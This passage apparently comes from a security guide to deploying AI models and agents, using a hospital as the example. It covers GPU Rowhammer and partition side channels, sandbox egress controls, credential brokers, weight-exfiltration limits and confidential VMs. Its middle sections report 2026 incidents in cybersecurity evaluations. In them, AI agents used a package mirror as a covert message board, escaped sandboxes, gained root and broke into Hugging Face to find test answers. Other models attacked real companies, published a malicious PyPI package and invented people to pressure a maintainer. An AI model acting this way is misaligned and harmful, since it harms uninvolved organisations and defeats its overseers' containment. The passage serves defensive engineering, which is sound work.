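ECC protected GPUs against Rowhammer attacks for about a year, until *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) raised the number of bit flips on an A6000 from 16 per gigabyte to more than 114,000. Memory chips track heavily used rows and refresh their neighbors, so earlier attacks had spent many of their accesses on decoy rows. The researchers worked out when these refreshes happen and accessed the rows next to their target far more often in between.

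With so many flips, some fall close together. ECC on these cards corrects one flipped bit in every 16 bytes and detects two, but if three flip, it may change the data to another wrong value. On an A6000 with ECC on, about once an hour the attack caused an error that ECC could not correct. Each error stopped every program on the GPU until a reset, so tenants lost availability in this test. The researchers also gained root on the host, in a setting where the attacker was the GPU's only user. Finding a suitable group of bits took four days, and using it took under two minutes.

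NVIDIA published new guidance in August 2026. According to OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research, NVIDIA recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, choosing data center products where security matters most, watching for memory errors and reviewing who shares each GPU. No driver update fully fixes the problem. NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host, but Lin and colleagues report reaching the host with the IOMMU on when three bits flipped together. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* gave 15 November as the release date for the exploit code.

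GPUThor worked only on workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. It produced no bit flips on the tested GPUs that have high-bandwidth memory, the type in data center GPUs such as the A100 and H100. A hospital serving a large model would probably rent one of those, so its immediate risk is low. It should still ask about ECC if it rents a cheaper card. GPUBreach found two cloud providers offering A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default, and the provider used for GPUThor's tests on smaller cards gave customers no way to turn it on.

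### Leaks between hardware partitions

Partitions stop one tenant from reading another's memory, but they do not hide everything a tenant does. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) reports that partitions share a cache of recent address translations, which two cooperating programs can use to pass messages.

Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found that partitions of NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a processor and a GPU in one module, also share a limited pool of access counters. The GPU uses these to count its accesses to each region of the processor's memory, and after 256 accesses the driver moves the data closer to the GPU. A spy can access its own page 254 times, wait, and then access it twice more. If the page does not move, another tenant's activity has taken over the counter. The spy can also look for other tenants' activity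 by timing how long the driver takes to move a page, since the driver serves every partition.

Two cooperating programs in separate partitions could send about 8,500 bits a second this way. Sending 100 GB of weights at that rate would take roughly three years, and the sender would already need access to them. The more realistic risk is that an attacker learns about the victim's work. The timing method identified which language model a neighbor was running with around 90% accuracy. It also estimated the length of the text being processed to within about five tokens on average, but did not recover the text itself.

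NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that their attack does not require the attacker and victim to share NVLink. In *NVBleed*, Zhang and Marquez (2025) observed leakage between GPUs in different virtual machines on Google Cloud, which is also hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's assurance about NVLink. They could use the leakage to tell which character another customer was rendering in a 3D graphics program. So even a tenant with a whole GPU may leak information through the links to other GPUs.

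### What a tenant can rent

Google Cloud attaches whole GPUs to its virtual machines by passthrough. Customers who run untrusted code can add a gVisor sandbox inside the virtual machine at no extra charge, on GPUs from the older T4 to the B200. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* warns that the sandbox does not stop every NVIDIA driver vulnerability, and it advises against time-sharing a GPU between sandboxes because the GPU does not fully isolate them. Operators who build their own service can use NVIDIA's tools to assign whole GPUs to virtual machines under Kubernetes.

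A whole GPU in its own virtual machine is the best of these choices for the hospital, but it separates the hospital only from other customers. If the agent's scripts run on the same GPU as the model, then once again only the driver's page tables separate the untrusted code from the licensed weights. Most of the scripts don't need a GPU and can run in microVMs without one. Any script that does need one should run on a different GPU from the model, in a separate virtual machine.

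## Network access, credentials and shared services outside the sandbox

A microVM with no network connection would confine the agent's scripts well, but the scripts have to query the patient database, install statistics libraries and pass results back to the model. The hospital therefore has to open some routes out of the sandbox, and its security then depends on the systems those routes reach.

### Services that join the trusted computing base

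A package mirror is an internal server that keeps copies of public software libraries, so programs can install them without contacting the internet. A web proxy forwards requests to outside sites. A tool server carries out actions for the agent, such as running a database query. Most of these services require a password or key, so the sandbox often holds credentials too.

Shared services outside the sandbox join its trusted computing base, because each can do something that the code inside can't. A package mirror, for example, usually has its own internet connection, which it uses to fetch new libraries. If a script in the sandbox can get the mirror to fetch any address it chooses, the script has internet access even though the sandbox has no connection of its own. Security researchers call this kind of flaw server-side request forgery. Companies mostly run package mirrors for their own programmers,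 who have little reason to attack them, but an agent stuck on a task may have a reason to.

### Default-deny networking and allowlists

Operators usually start by blocking all traffic leaving the sandbox (its egress), then permit a short list of destinations, called an allowlist. Anthropic's developer guide *Securely deploying AI agents* describes how to do this with a container that has no network connection. The container's only way out is a socket, a channel between programs on one machine, which leads to a proxy on the host. The proxy checks each requested destination against the allowlist, forwards or refuses the request, and logs it. A microVM can work the same way, with no network card and one virtual socket to the host's proxy.

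How much a proxy protects depends on how much of the traffic it can read. Most web traffic is encrypted, and a simple proxy can read only the site name that a program gives when it opens the connection. Large hosting networks serve many sites from the same addresses, so a program may be able to name a permitted site and then request a different one inside the encrypted connection. This is known as domain fronting, and Anthropic acknowledges that its lightweight sandbox tool is open to it by default.

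A proxy can close the gap by decrypting the traffic, inspecting it and re-encrypting it before sending it on. The hospital has to install the proxy's certificate inside the sandbox so that programs accept the proxy in place of the real site. It also has to guard the proxy closely, because every password and patient record passes through it in readable form. Some programs ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly. If the sandbox has no network connection of its own, those attempts fail, which is inconvenient but safe.

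Even a proxy that inspects all traffic can let data out, because many permitted sites accept uploads. If the hospital allows a code-sharing site so that scripts can download libraries, a script may be able to post patient records there.

### Credential brokers

A script that holds the database password can leak it. A credential broker prevents this by keeping the password outside the sandbox. The script sends its query without a password to the broker, which checks the query against the hospital's rules, adds the password and forwards the query to the database. A web proxy can act as the broker only if it can read the traffic, because it can't insert a key into an encrypted request. If it can't read the traffic, a tool server can act as the broker instead. For example, an agent can send its code changes to a tool server that holds the login for the code repository.

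Credentials also get into sandboxes by accident. Programmers often store them in settings files beside their code, so Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a code directory can expose database passwords and cloud keys.

A broker stops a script from copying a password and using it elsewhere later, but not from misusing the access while it runs. If the broker forwards every query, a script can read all the patient records without seeing the password. The hospital should give the broker an account that can read only what the agent needs. It should also protect the broker as carefully as the database, because the broker holds the credentials for everything the agent can use.

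### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of agents escaping a sandbox through a supporting service happened at OpenAI in 2026. The company tests how well its models find and exploit software flaws, and it switches off some safeguards during these tests to measure the models' full capabilities. One test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to develop a working exploit.

According to OpenAI's technical report, each run had its own container with a command line, Python and other tools, and OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. Some workloads could reach the web through a filtering service called WebCache, while others were supposed to have no internet access. Containers got software from internal package mirrors, including a self-hosted copy of JFrog's Artifactory. Many workloads logged in to this mirror with the same credential.

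That credential let agents write to the mirror as well as read from it. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent couldn't reach a file it needed, so it left a note on the mirror asking other agents to upload the file. Others found the note and added their own, and the mirror became a message board. The agents didn't need a software flaw to do this, because OpenAI had kept the containers apart but given them all write access to the same mirror.

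The other boundaries failed over the next two months.

| Date in 2026 | Boundary | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Separation between runs | The shared credential let agents exchange messages through the mirror |
| 26 May | No internet access | Server-side request forgery in the mirror |
| 26 June | Limits on what ordinary users could do on the mirror | A flaw in how the mirror renewed login tokens gave agents administrator rights |
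| 8 July | No internet access, after OpenAI rebuilt the mirror | Agents found another way to make the mirror relay their requests |
| 9 July | The sandbox around the test | Two agents separately gained root on the virtual machine beneath it |
| 13 July | Administrator rights on the rebuilt mirror | Unsafe handling of package data let agents run code on the mirror and copy the key that signs its login tokens |
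| 19 July | The container that held the mirror | A publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel gave agents root on the machine underneath |

On 9 July, one of the agents with root on the virtual machine tried to reach the internet directly. The sandbox had already failed, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then reached the internet through the mirror, which the controls allowed it to use and which had internet access of its own.

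WebCache had a similar weakness. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload found login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets and runs small programs for its users. The agents used a token to set up a relay there and sent a Google search through it. A filter that checks only the destination would have treated the search as a request to Hugging Face.

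### The alerts before the breach

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before the agents attacked another company. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed message-board activity and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network for open services. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the mirror both as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

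The agents then used the mirror so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. An alert the next day led responders to an unauthorised user account and to plugins that could run commands, both signs that someone had administrator control. OpenAI took the mirror offline, rebuilt it without the shared credential and blocked the vulnerable functions. It reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the public internet again.

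The responders had fixed the flaws they knew about but left in place a design that let untrusted code communicate with a complicated, internet-connected service. OpenAI says that its incident response leaders did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

### The damage at Hugging Face

The agents were looking for solutions to their test tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Several agents inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions.

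On 10 July, an agent found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. The next day, agents uploaded datasets designed to exploit flaws in the servers that process them. The first ones made a server disclose its own credentials, and a later one made it run the agents' commands. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one program to having administrator access across several clusters of machines.

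By 13 July they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained root on at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data, including a 731 MB file belonging to another security benchmark. They controlled the captured servers by leaving commands in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, where the servers collected them every five seconds. An allowlist would probably not have blocked this, because the servers would have needed access to that site for their normal work.

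Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI found this out on 20 July, while investigating an alert about the agents' attacks on its own systems. By then agents had used the kernel flaw to take over a cluster inside OpenAI and had read 956 stored secrets. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model were both involved, and the research model did most of the damage. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

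### OpenAI's new rules for untrusted code

On 20 July, OpenAI required every workload in this research environment to run in a microVM and at first blocked all outbound access. It later removed the mirror from the environment. Under its new security design, high-risk or untrusted model code must run in a virtual machine behind two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. Such code may not reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a caching service for workflows that need it.

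The microVM is probably the less important part of this rule. A microVM with a route to the same mirror would have given the agents the same way out. A second network layer doesn't help either if both layers permit traffic to the mirror and nothing restricts where the mirror can connect. OpenAI's plan addresses this by requiring staff to isolate, restrict or replace any service that untrusted code can still reach. The hospital's equivalent would be a mirror that holds only approved libraries, gives scripts read-only access and has no internet connection. Staff would copy new libraries in by a separate route.

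OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That may be true, but the staff on call in June had an accurate alert and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

### Internet access left open by mistake

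After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. The models did not have to defeat a sandbox, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner, Irregular, had left the machines in Irregular's test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told that there was no connection.

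The most serious incident involved a fictional company whose name matched a real web domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, but that did not make it stop.

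In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious library on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The library was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model then stole and used the company's credentials. A package mirror that copies new releases automatically could have passed the library on to everyone using the mirror.

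In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached had noticed the attack. Anthropic hadn't noticed either, and the earliest of these incidents dated from April. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that in August a much larger search found a fourth incident, which had happened in January in a test built by the same partner.

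Before each test, someone could have run a program inside the sandbox that tried to reach an outside address, which would probably have exposed the mistake. The hospital should run the same check, because having a setting meant to block internet access doesn't show that access is blocked.

### Internet access opened on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access in July 2026 so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

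In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says that in several cases this depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

AISI's agents ran in virtual machines and used a connection that AISI had given them. None tried to break out or to attack AISI's own systems. *An AI agent faked identities to plant malware* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case as one of several in which agents had broken out of their tests, which is wrong about the sandbox.

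AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other tests and is now adding them to these exercises, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

Agents that only need to download tools can get them from a well-restricted package mirror instead of the open internet. OpenAI's agents escaped through a mirror, but only after finding and exploiting flaws in it, whereas AISI's agents could contact strangers from the start.

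### How long it takes to copy a model

Allowlists and brokers control where data can go. Another approach is to limit how much data can leave, which suits model weights because they are large. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) makes this argument, contrasting weights with smaller secrets such as emails and source code.

Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte (8 × 10^12 bits) and the only connection out of the data center carries 1 megabit (10^6 bits) a second. Even if an attacker uses the whole connection, copying the weights takes 8 × 10^12 / 10^6 = 8 × 10^6 seconds, or about 93 days, during which the defenders can notice the theft.

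The calculation holds however many machines the attacker controls, as long as the attacker can't change the limit. An attacker may be able to change a limit set in software. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to create new public entry points to its cloud network. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for AI developers, therefore calls for hardware that caps the flow of data out of the area where the weights are kept.

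Customer traffic is the main reason it's hard to set a low limit on outbound data. The post *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates very roughly that OpenAI produces 1 terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size. A connection that can carry all that text can also carry out the whole model in a day. A thief moving it that fast would have to crowd out every customer, which somebody would surely notice, but the margin between serving customers and allowing theft is still small.

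Text compresses much better than weights do, so developers can compress replies before sending them and lower the limit on outgoing data accordingly. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues reduced chatbot replies to about a tenth of their original size. They used a language model to predict each next word, so only words it predicted poorly took up much space. With the limit lowered to match, copying out the weights would take ten days instead of one.

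The post also describes a more extreme method, in which a small model outside the protected area drafts an answer and improves it using ten yes-or-no answers from the large model inside, so only ten bits leave the protected area per question. This corrected 23% to 72% of the problems the small model had got wrong on its own in easier tests, and 7% to 38% in harder ones. The post says the method isn't ready for real use.

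### What defeats an egress limit

The table shows how long different thefts would take over connections of 1 megabit a second.

| What the attacker copies | Amount of data | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The full weights | 1 TB | 93 days |
| The weights, compressed 16 times | 62.5 GB | Just under 6 days |
| The full weights, over 100 such connections | 1 TB | 22 hours |
| A small add-on that adapts a model to a special task | 100 MB | 13 minutes |
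| An encryption key | 32 bytes | Less than a thousandth of a second |

Thieves can compress a model's weights far more than a company running the model would, because they don't need the weights to work immediately and can repair the damage later with some extra training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, grouped a model's weights, replaced each group with the nearest entry in a short list, and repeated the process on the remaining errors. A model with 1.5 billion weights, compressed to 1.15 bits per weight and then retrained, scored 54.9% on a general knowledge test, compared with 56.5% before compression. The paper reports this as 16-fold compression, although from the usual 16 bits per weight it is closer to 14-fold.

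The evidence for large models is weaker. A model with 7 billion weights scored 61.2% at 2.26 bits per weight, down from 70.5%, though it had much less retraining. The paper also suggests that 160-fold compression may be possible for a model with 70 billion weights, but that figure is based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. The researchers did not test whether the model still worked.

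Using many channels helps the attacker in two ways. If every server or data center has its own limit, the limits add up, so a defender has to cap the total. The attacker can also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary replies to many customer accounts. Brown and colleagues estimate the number of days this takes as

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of each reply that can carry hidden data.

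Their example is a model with 1.8 trillion weights, or 2.88 × 10^13 bits. They assume the attacker controls 200,000 accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day (240,000 bits), and can use a tenth of each reply. That gives the attacker 4.8 × 10^9 bits a day, so the theft takes 6,000 days uncompressed and about 188 days with 32-fold compression. If every account also receives one image a day, the compressed theft takes less than four days. These assumptions favor the attacker, but they show that an output limit high enough for images or video protects the weights much less than one set for text.

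A defender can make it harder to exfiltrate model weights by requiring every outgoing message to match an incoming request, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends. Changing the weights has helped less. When Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, its compressed size grew by only 3% to 10%.

The most serious gap for the hospital is that an egress limit does little to protect small secrets. If one patient's text record takes up 10 KB, 10,000 records come to 100 MB, which even the 1-megabit connection would carry out in 13 minutes. An egress limit therefore mostly protects the model's owner, and the hospital has to rely on allowlists, brokers and narrow database permissions. None of these limits applies to someone who can physically remove a disk.

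Anthropic introduced an egress limit in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* calls the controls preliminary and explains that security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The company expected to lower the limits over time until it became very difficult to copy the weights before being detected. OpenAI's plan after the July incident includes alarms for unusual volumes of data on approved connections. These alarms depend on someone responding in time, whereas a fixed cap slows a theft regardless.

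## How confidential virtual machines keep the host out

The hospital's microVMs, allowlists and credential brokers do not stop the host's administrators from copying patient records and model weights out of memory. A confidential virtual machine is designed to prevent this. The hypervisor still starts the virtual machine, gives it memory and processor time, and can stop it, but should not be able to read or alter the code and data inside.

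The two main designs are Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging). Each puts a trusted component between the hypervisor and the guest. In TDX, that component is the TDX Module, an Intel-signed program that runs in a processor mode closed to the hypervisor. SEV-SNP divides this role between checks built into the main processor and the AMD Secure Processor, a small on-chip controller that runs AMD's firmware.

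### Enclaves, the earlier form

Intel's earlier technology, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), dates from 2015 and protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. A programmer puts the sensitive part of an application in an enclave, a region of memory that the processor encrypts and closes to all other software, including the operating system. The rest of the application handles files and network traffic.

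This works well for small pieces of code, such as the code that holds a password vault, but poorly for the hospital's model server, which is large and needs a GPU. ANSSI lists slow input and output, programming restrictions and the lack of GPU support among the reasons that chip makers moved on to protecting whole virtual machines. Some developers had already built frameworks that run an entire application inside an enclave, but these added back to the trusted computing base much of the code that splitting the program had removed.

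A confidential virtual machine runs existing applications unchanged, though its operating system needs some new code. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article about AMD's SEV-SNP design, reports that SEV-SNP slowed three standard processor benchmarks by about 2% to 4%.

### Starting the machine

Intel's specification for the TDX Module describes how a hypervisor builds a confidential virtual machine:

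1. The hypervisor picks an unused key number and asks the module to create the machine. The processor generates a new encryption key under that number, and the hypervisor never sees the key.
2. The hypervisor gives the module some memory pages, where the module keeps the machine's settings and the state of its virtual processors.
3. The hypervisor loads a start-up image containing firmware and a boot loader. The module copies each page into the new machine's memory and encrypts it with the machine's key. It also computes a hash, a kind of fingerprint, from the pages' addresses and contents.
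4. The hypervisor tells the module to finalise the hash. After that, no one can change it, and the machine can run.

AMD's process is similar. At the hypervisor's request, the Secure Processor installs the first pages and hashes their contents, addresses and types.

A dishonest hypervisor could load an altered image in step 3. The module would still start it, but the hash would be different. The hospital can check the hash, which is called attestation, and refuse to send any secrets if it is wrong. The start-up image is not secret in either design, so the hospital must not put passwords or keys in it. The disk key, patient records and model weights should arrive only after the check.

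### The same data gives the same ciphertext

An encryption engine in each memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. Data inside the processor, including its caches, is not encrypted.

Intel's servers use a method called AES-XTS. AES is a standard cipher that turns a 16-byte block of data into another 16-byte block under a secret key. AES-XTS encrypts a block *P* as

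C = E_K1(P xor T) xor T

Here *C* is the ciphertext, E_K1 is AES encryption with the key *K1*, and xor compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. The tweak *T* depends only on the block's address in memory and a second key, *K2*, so identical blocks at different addresses are encrypted differently.

But nothing in the formula changes over time. Suppose blocks are only four bits long and the guest stores a patient's test result as 0101 for positive and 0100 for negative. The values of *T* and the cipher's outputs below are made up.

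| What the guest writes | Address | T | P xor T | After encryption with K1 | Ciphertext C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (0101) | A | 0011 | 0110 | 1001 | 1010 |
| Negative (0100) | A | 0011 | 0111 | 0010 | 0001 |
| Positive again (0101) | A | 0011 | 0110 | 1001 | 1010 |
| Positive (0101) | B | 1100 | 1001 | 0111 | 1011 |

An observer watching address A sees 1010, then 0001, then 1010 again. Without either key, the observer learns that the result changed and then changed back. If the observer finds out the patient's result at any one of those times, they can infer the others from the ciphertext.

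Intel (2026) acknowledges in *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing* that an attacker who sees the ciphertext repeatedly can build a dictionary for each address. The danger is greatest for data with few possible values, such as a yes-or-no result. Programmers can mix random bits into sensitive data, but they have to change those bits at every write, because bits that stay the same only make the dictionary larger.

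Intel's encryption therefore works best against an attacker who sees the ciphertext only once, for example by removing the memory chips from a machine that has just been switched off.

### Why Intel gave up counters

Early SGX avoided this problem because its encryption engine kept a counter for each piece of protected memory and used a fresh value at every write, so the same data gave a new ciphertext each time. The counters also prevented replay, in which an attacker saves an old ciphertext and later puts it back, because the old ciphertext no longer matched the current counter.

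There are too many counters to fit inside the processor, so most have to be kept in ordinary memory, where an attacker could replay them too. SGX protected them with further counters, arranged in a tree whose top level never left the chip.

*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains why Intel dropped this tree on larger servers. Each extra level multiplies the amount of memory the tree can protect by eight, but it takes up storage and can add another memory access whenever the processor fetches data. Going from 128 MB to 1 TB, a factor of 8,192, would take five more levels. SGX's designers had expected programs to use small amounts of protected memory, but customers had begun to put whole applications in enclaves. Without the tree, the main overhead is a small encryption delay on each access.

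Intel gave up protection mainly against physical attackers, as its own documents show:

| Attack on memory | Early SGX | TDX and newer SGX, basic mode | With cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host software reads, alters or replays data | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| A physical attacker reads data | Protected | Partly protected | Partly protected |
| A physical attacker alters data | Protected | Not protected | Partly protected |
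| A physical attacker replays old data | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |

The last column describes an optional mode on some recent Intel server chips. It stores a 28-bit checksum, computed with a secret key, beside every 64 bytes of memory. An attacker who changes the data can't compute the matching checksum. The mode also protects better against Rowhammer attacks. It doesn't prevent replay, because an old block still matches its old checksum. The checksums take up space otherwise used for error correction, so the server becomes somewhat less reliable.

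This tradeoff was reasonable for customers worried about a hacked hypervisor or a dishonest remote administrator, but it is worse for those worried about people in the data center. No setting on current chips restores the protection early SGX offered.

### Checking who owns each page

Encryption alone does not keep a hostile hypervisor out. AMD's first version of SEV, from 2016, encrypted a guest's memory, but the hypervisor could still overwrite the ciphertext, replay an old copy or rearrange the guest's pages. AMD (2020) says in *AMD SEV-SNP* that the earlier versions assumed a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, whereas SEV-SNP treats it as malicious. Under SEV-SNP, a guest that reads its private memory gets either the value it last wrote or an error.

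AMD enforces this rule with a table that records the owner of every 4 KB page. Each entry takes 16 bytes, so a server with 1 TB of memory needs a 4 GB table. If a guest owns the page, the entry also records the address the guest uses for that page. After translating an address, the processor checks the result against the table. The hypervisor can assign pages through special instructions but can't edit the table directly.

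TDX marks ownership in smaller units, with one ownership bit for every 64 bytes of memory. Many servers keep these bits in the spare space for error correction. A write made with a confidential machine's private key sets the bit to 1, and any other write sets it to 0. The TDX Module also keeps the page tables for the guest's private memory, so the hypervisor has to go through the module to change them.

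| What the hypervisor tries | SEV-SNP | TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Read a private page | It gets ciphertext (in the 2020 design) | It gets a fixed pattern, without even the ciphertext |
| Write to a private page | The processor blocks the write | The write destroys the data, and the guest gets an error when it next reads it |
| Put a different page at an address the guest is using | The guest gets an error when it uses the address | The guest can't use the new page until it accepts it, and accepting it fills it with zeros |

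AMD gives an example of the third attack. The guest's address A maps to page X, and the guest has validated this mapping with an instruction that only it can use. The hypervisor assigns a different page, Y, to the same address and changes its own page tables so that A maps to Y. When the guest next uses A, the processor raises an error because the guest never validated Y. Since the guest has already validated A, it can treat the error as a sign of attack and shut down.

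This defence depends on the guest's kernel never validating the same address twice. If the kernel validated Y to clear the error, the hypervisor could switch between the two pages, and the guest would see only some of the data it had written.

The guest's data is also in the processor's registers while the guest runs. Both designs save the registers in protected memory before control returns to the hypervisor. AMD added this protection in 2017; the first version of SEV lacked it, so a hypervisor could read whatever the registers held when the guest stopped.

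### Sending data to disk and over the network

A confidential virtual machine still needs the host's disks and network cards, which can't read its private memory. The guest therefore marks some pages as shared, and the host can read and change anything in them.

Suppose the agent has made a list of patients whose kidney function fell, and the guest saves it to disk. The guest's disk encryption first encrypts the list in private memory. The kernel then copies the ciphertext to a shared page, and the host writes it to the disk. These steps run in reverse when the guest reads the file. A reply to the doctor takes a similar route through the virtual network card, and the connection's encryption protects it.

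The hardware doesn't encrypt the data a guest sends to ordinary devices. Intel's specification leaves the guest's own software to protect it, and AMD strongly recommends encrypting the whole disk. If the hospital's model server writes its logs to an unencrypted disk, the operator can read every prompt in them, even though the guest's memory is encrypted.

Even if the disk is encrypted, the host could return last week's version of a file, which would still decrypt correctly. Reshetova and Bilbao list freshness, along with confidentiality and integrity, among the properties that a misbehaving host can attack as data passes through it. A guest that needs up-to-date records has to check that they are current itself, for example by keeping a version number somewhere the host can't change.

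Copying everything through shared pages also slows down programs that move a lot of data. Newer versions of both designs, called SEV-TIO and TDX Connect, let a guest check a device's identity and then give the device direct access to private memory, which is especially useful for GPUs.

### Why the guest has to distrust its devices

A confidential virtual machine gets its virtual devices and much of its information about the hardware from an untrusted hypervisor. Both designs keep the hypervisor from changing the guest's private memory undetected, but false information from the hypervisor can cause the guest to corrupt that memory itself.

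AMD describes how a hypervisor could harm a guest by giving it false information about the processor. Software uses the CPUID instruction to find out what the processor can do, and hypervisors usually intercept it and supply the answer. One of these answers is the amount of memory needed to save the processor's registers. If the hypervisor gives a number that is too small, the guest sets aside too little memory, and the processor writes past the end of it when it saves the registers. SEV-SNP has an optional feature in which the Secure Processor checks the hypervisor's CPUID answers.

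A hypervisor can also attack a guest through interrupts, which are signals that make the processor stop what it is doing and deal with an event, such as the arrival of network data. Operating systems expect certain interrupts only at certain times, and a hypervisor can send one when the guest's kernel isn't ready for it. In one of SEV-SNP's optional modes, the hypervisor can send only one kind of signal, and the guest then looks up what happened and decides when to handle it.

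Shared pages need similar care because the host can change them at any moment. Suppose a message from the virtual network card has a listed length of 100 bytes. The driver checks the length, and the host then changes it to 10,000 before the driver copies the message. To be safe, the driver has to copy the length into private memory first, then check and use only that copy.

*Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) reports that Linux guests under TDX allow only a limited list of drivers that developers have hardened against hostile input. The hospital should keep that list short and not add drivers for convenience.

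### What the customer still has to trust

Customers must trust the chip maker most of all. With TDX, they must trust Intel's processors, the TDX Module and the programs that load it, and Intel's services for verifying its chips. Intel publishes the module's source code, but *Intel TDX Demystified* points out that customers must still trust that the version Intel signed matches the code they reviewed. AMD likewise treats its chip and Secure Processor as fully trusted. ANSSI noted in October 2025 that none of the main designs had gone through a Common Criteria evaluation, the usual international certification for security products.

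AMD also treats the virtual machine as fully trusted. For the hospital, that includes its kernel, the model server, every library and any agent script that runs there without its own sandbox.

A confidential virtual machine may also contain the cloud operator's own code. Microsoft's Azure, for example, adds a small layer between the hypervisor and the guest's operating system. This layer handles the new security rules so that customers can keep using older operating systems, and it can use hardware privilege levels that SEV-SNP provides inside the guest. But a customer who wanted to exclude the operator then has to trust software that the operator wrote. ANSSI says this is common, since operators typically supply the firmware that starts a confidential virtual machine, often without letting customers inspect or replace it.

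### What the vendors do not promise

Neither design guarantees that the virtual machine will keep running. AMD states that a malicious hypervisor can always choose never to run a guest. AMD does promise that a guest can't take over the server and lock out the hypervisor. The operator needs that protection to rent the server to anyone else. The hospital would need a contract and a backup elsewhere to protect its service.

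The vendors also limit their promises about physical attacks. In its white paper on TDX, Intel claims protection against most software attacks but only "many hardware-based attacks". AMD says its encryption can protect data in memory chips that an attacker removes and analyses elsewhere, but it excludes attacks on the memory connection while the machine is running, calling them very complex and demanding.

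Researchers have since carried out attacks of this kind on Intel's SGX by putting a device between the processor and its memory. Intel (2025) replied that the attacks were outside the scope of its memory encryption, as its 2021 paper had said, and that it did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public record of a vulnerability. A customer who had read only that the memory was encrypted could easily have expected more protection. Intel advises finding out how well the machines are physically protected, so the hospital has to ask who can enter the data center.

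Customers are also mostly responsible for guarding against side channels. AMD does not prevent a hypervisor from tracking which memory pages a guest uses or reading the processor's performance counters. It argues that this information usually reveals which program is running, which is less sensitive than the program's data. That is often true, but a program's memory accesses can depend on its data, and AMD tells developers of cryptographic software to write code that avoids such leaks. Intel acknowledges that one of its protections, which stops the host from using a second address to reach a guest's cached data, can help an attacker see more precisely which memory the guest uses.

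Finally, the hardware does not correct mistakes in the guest's software. ANSSI's examples include a weak password and a database that runs commands hidden in a user's input.

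## Attestation and the release of model keys

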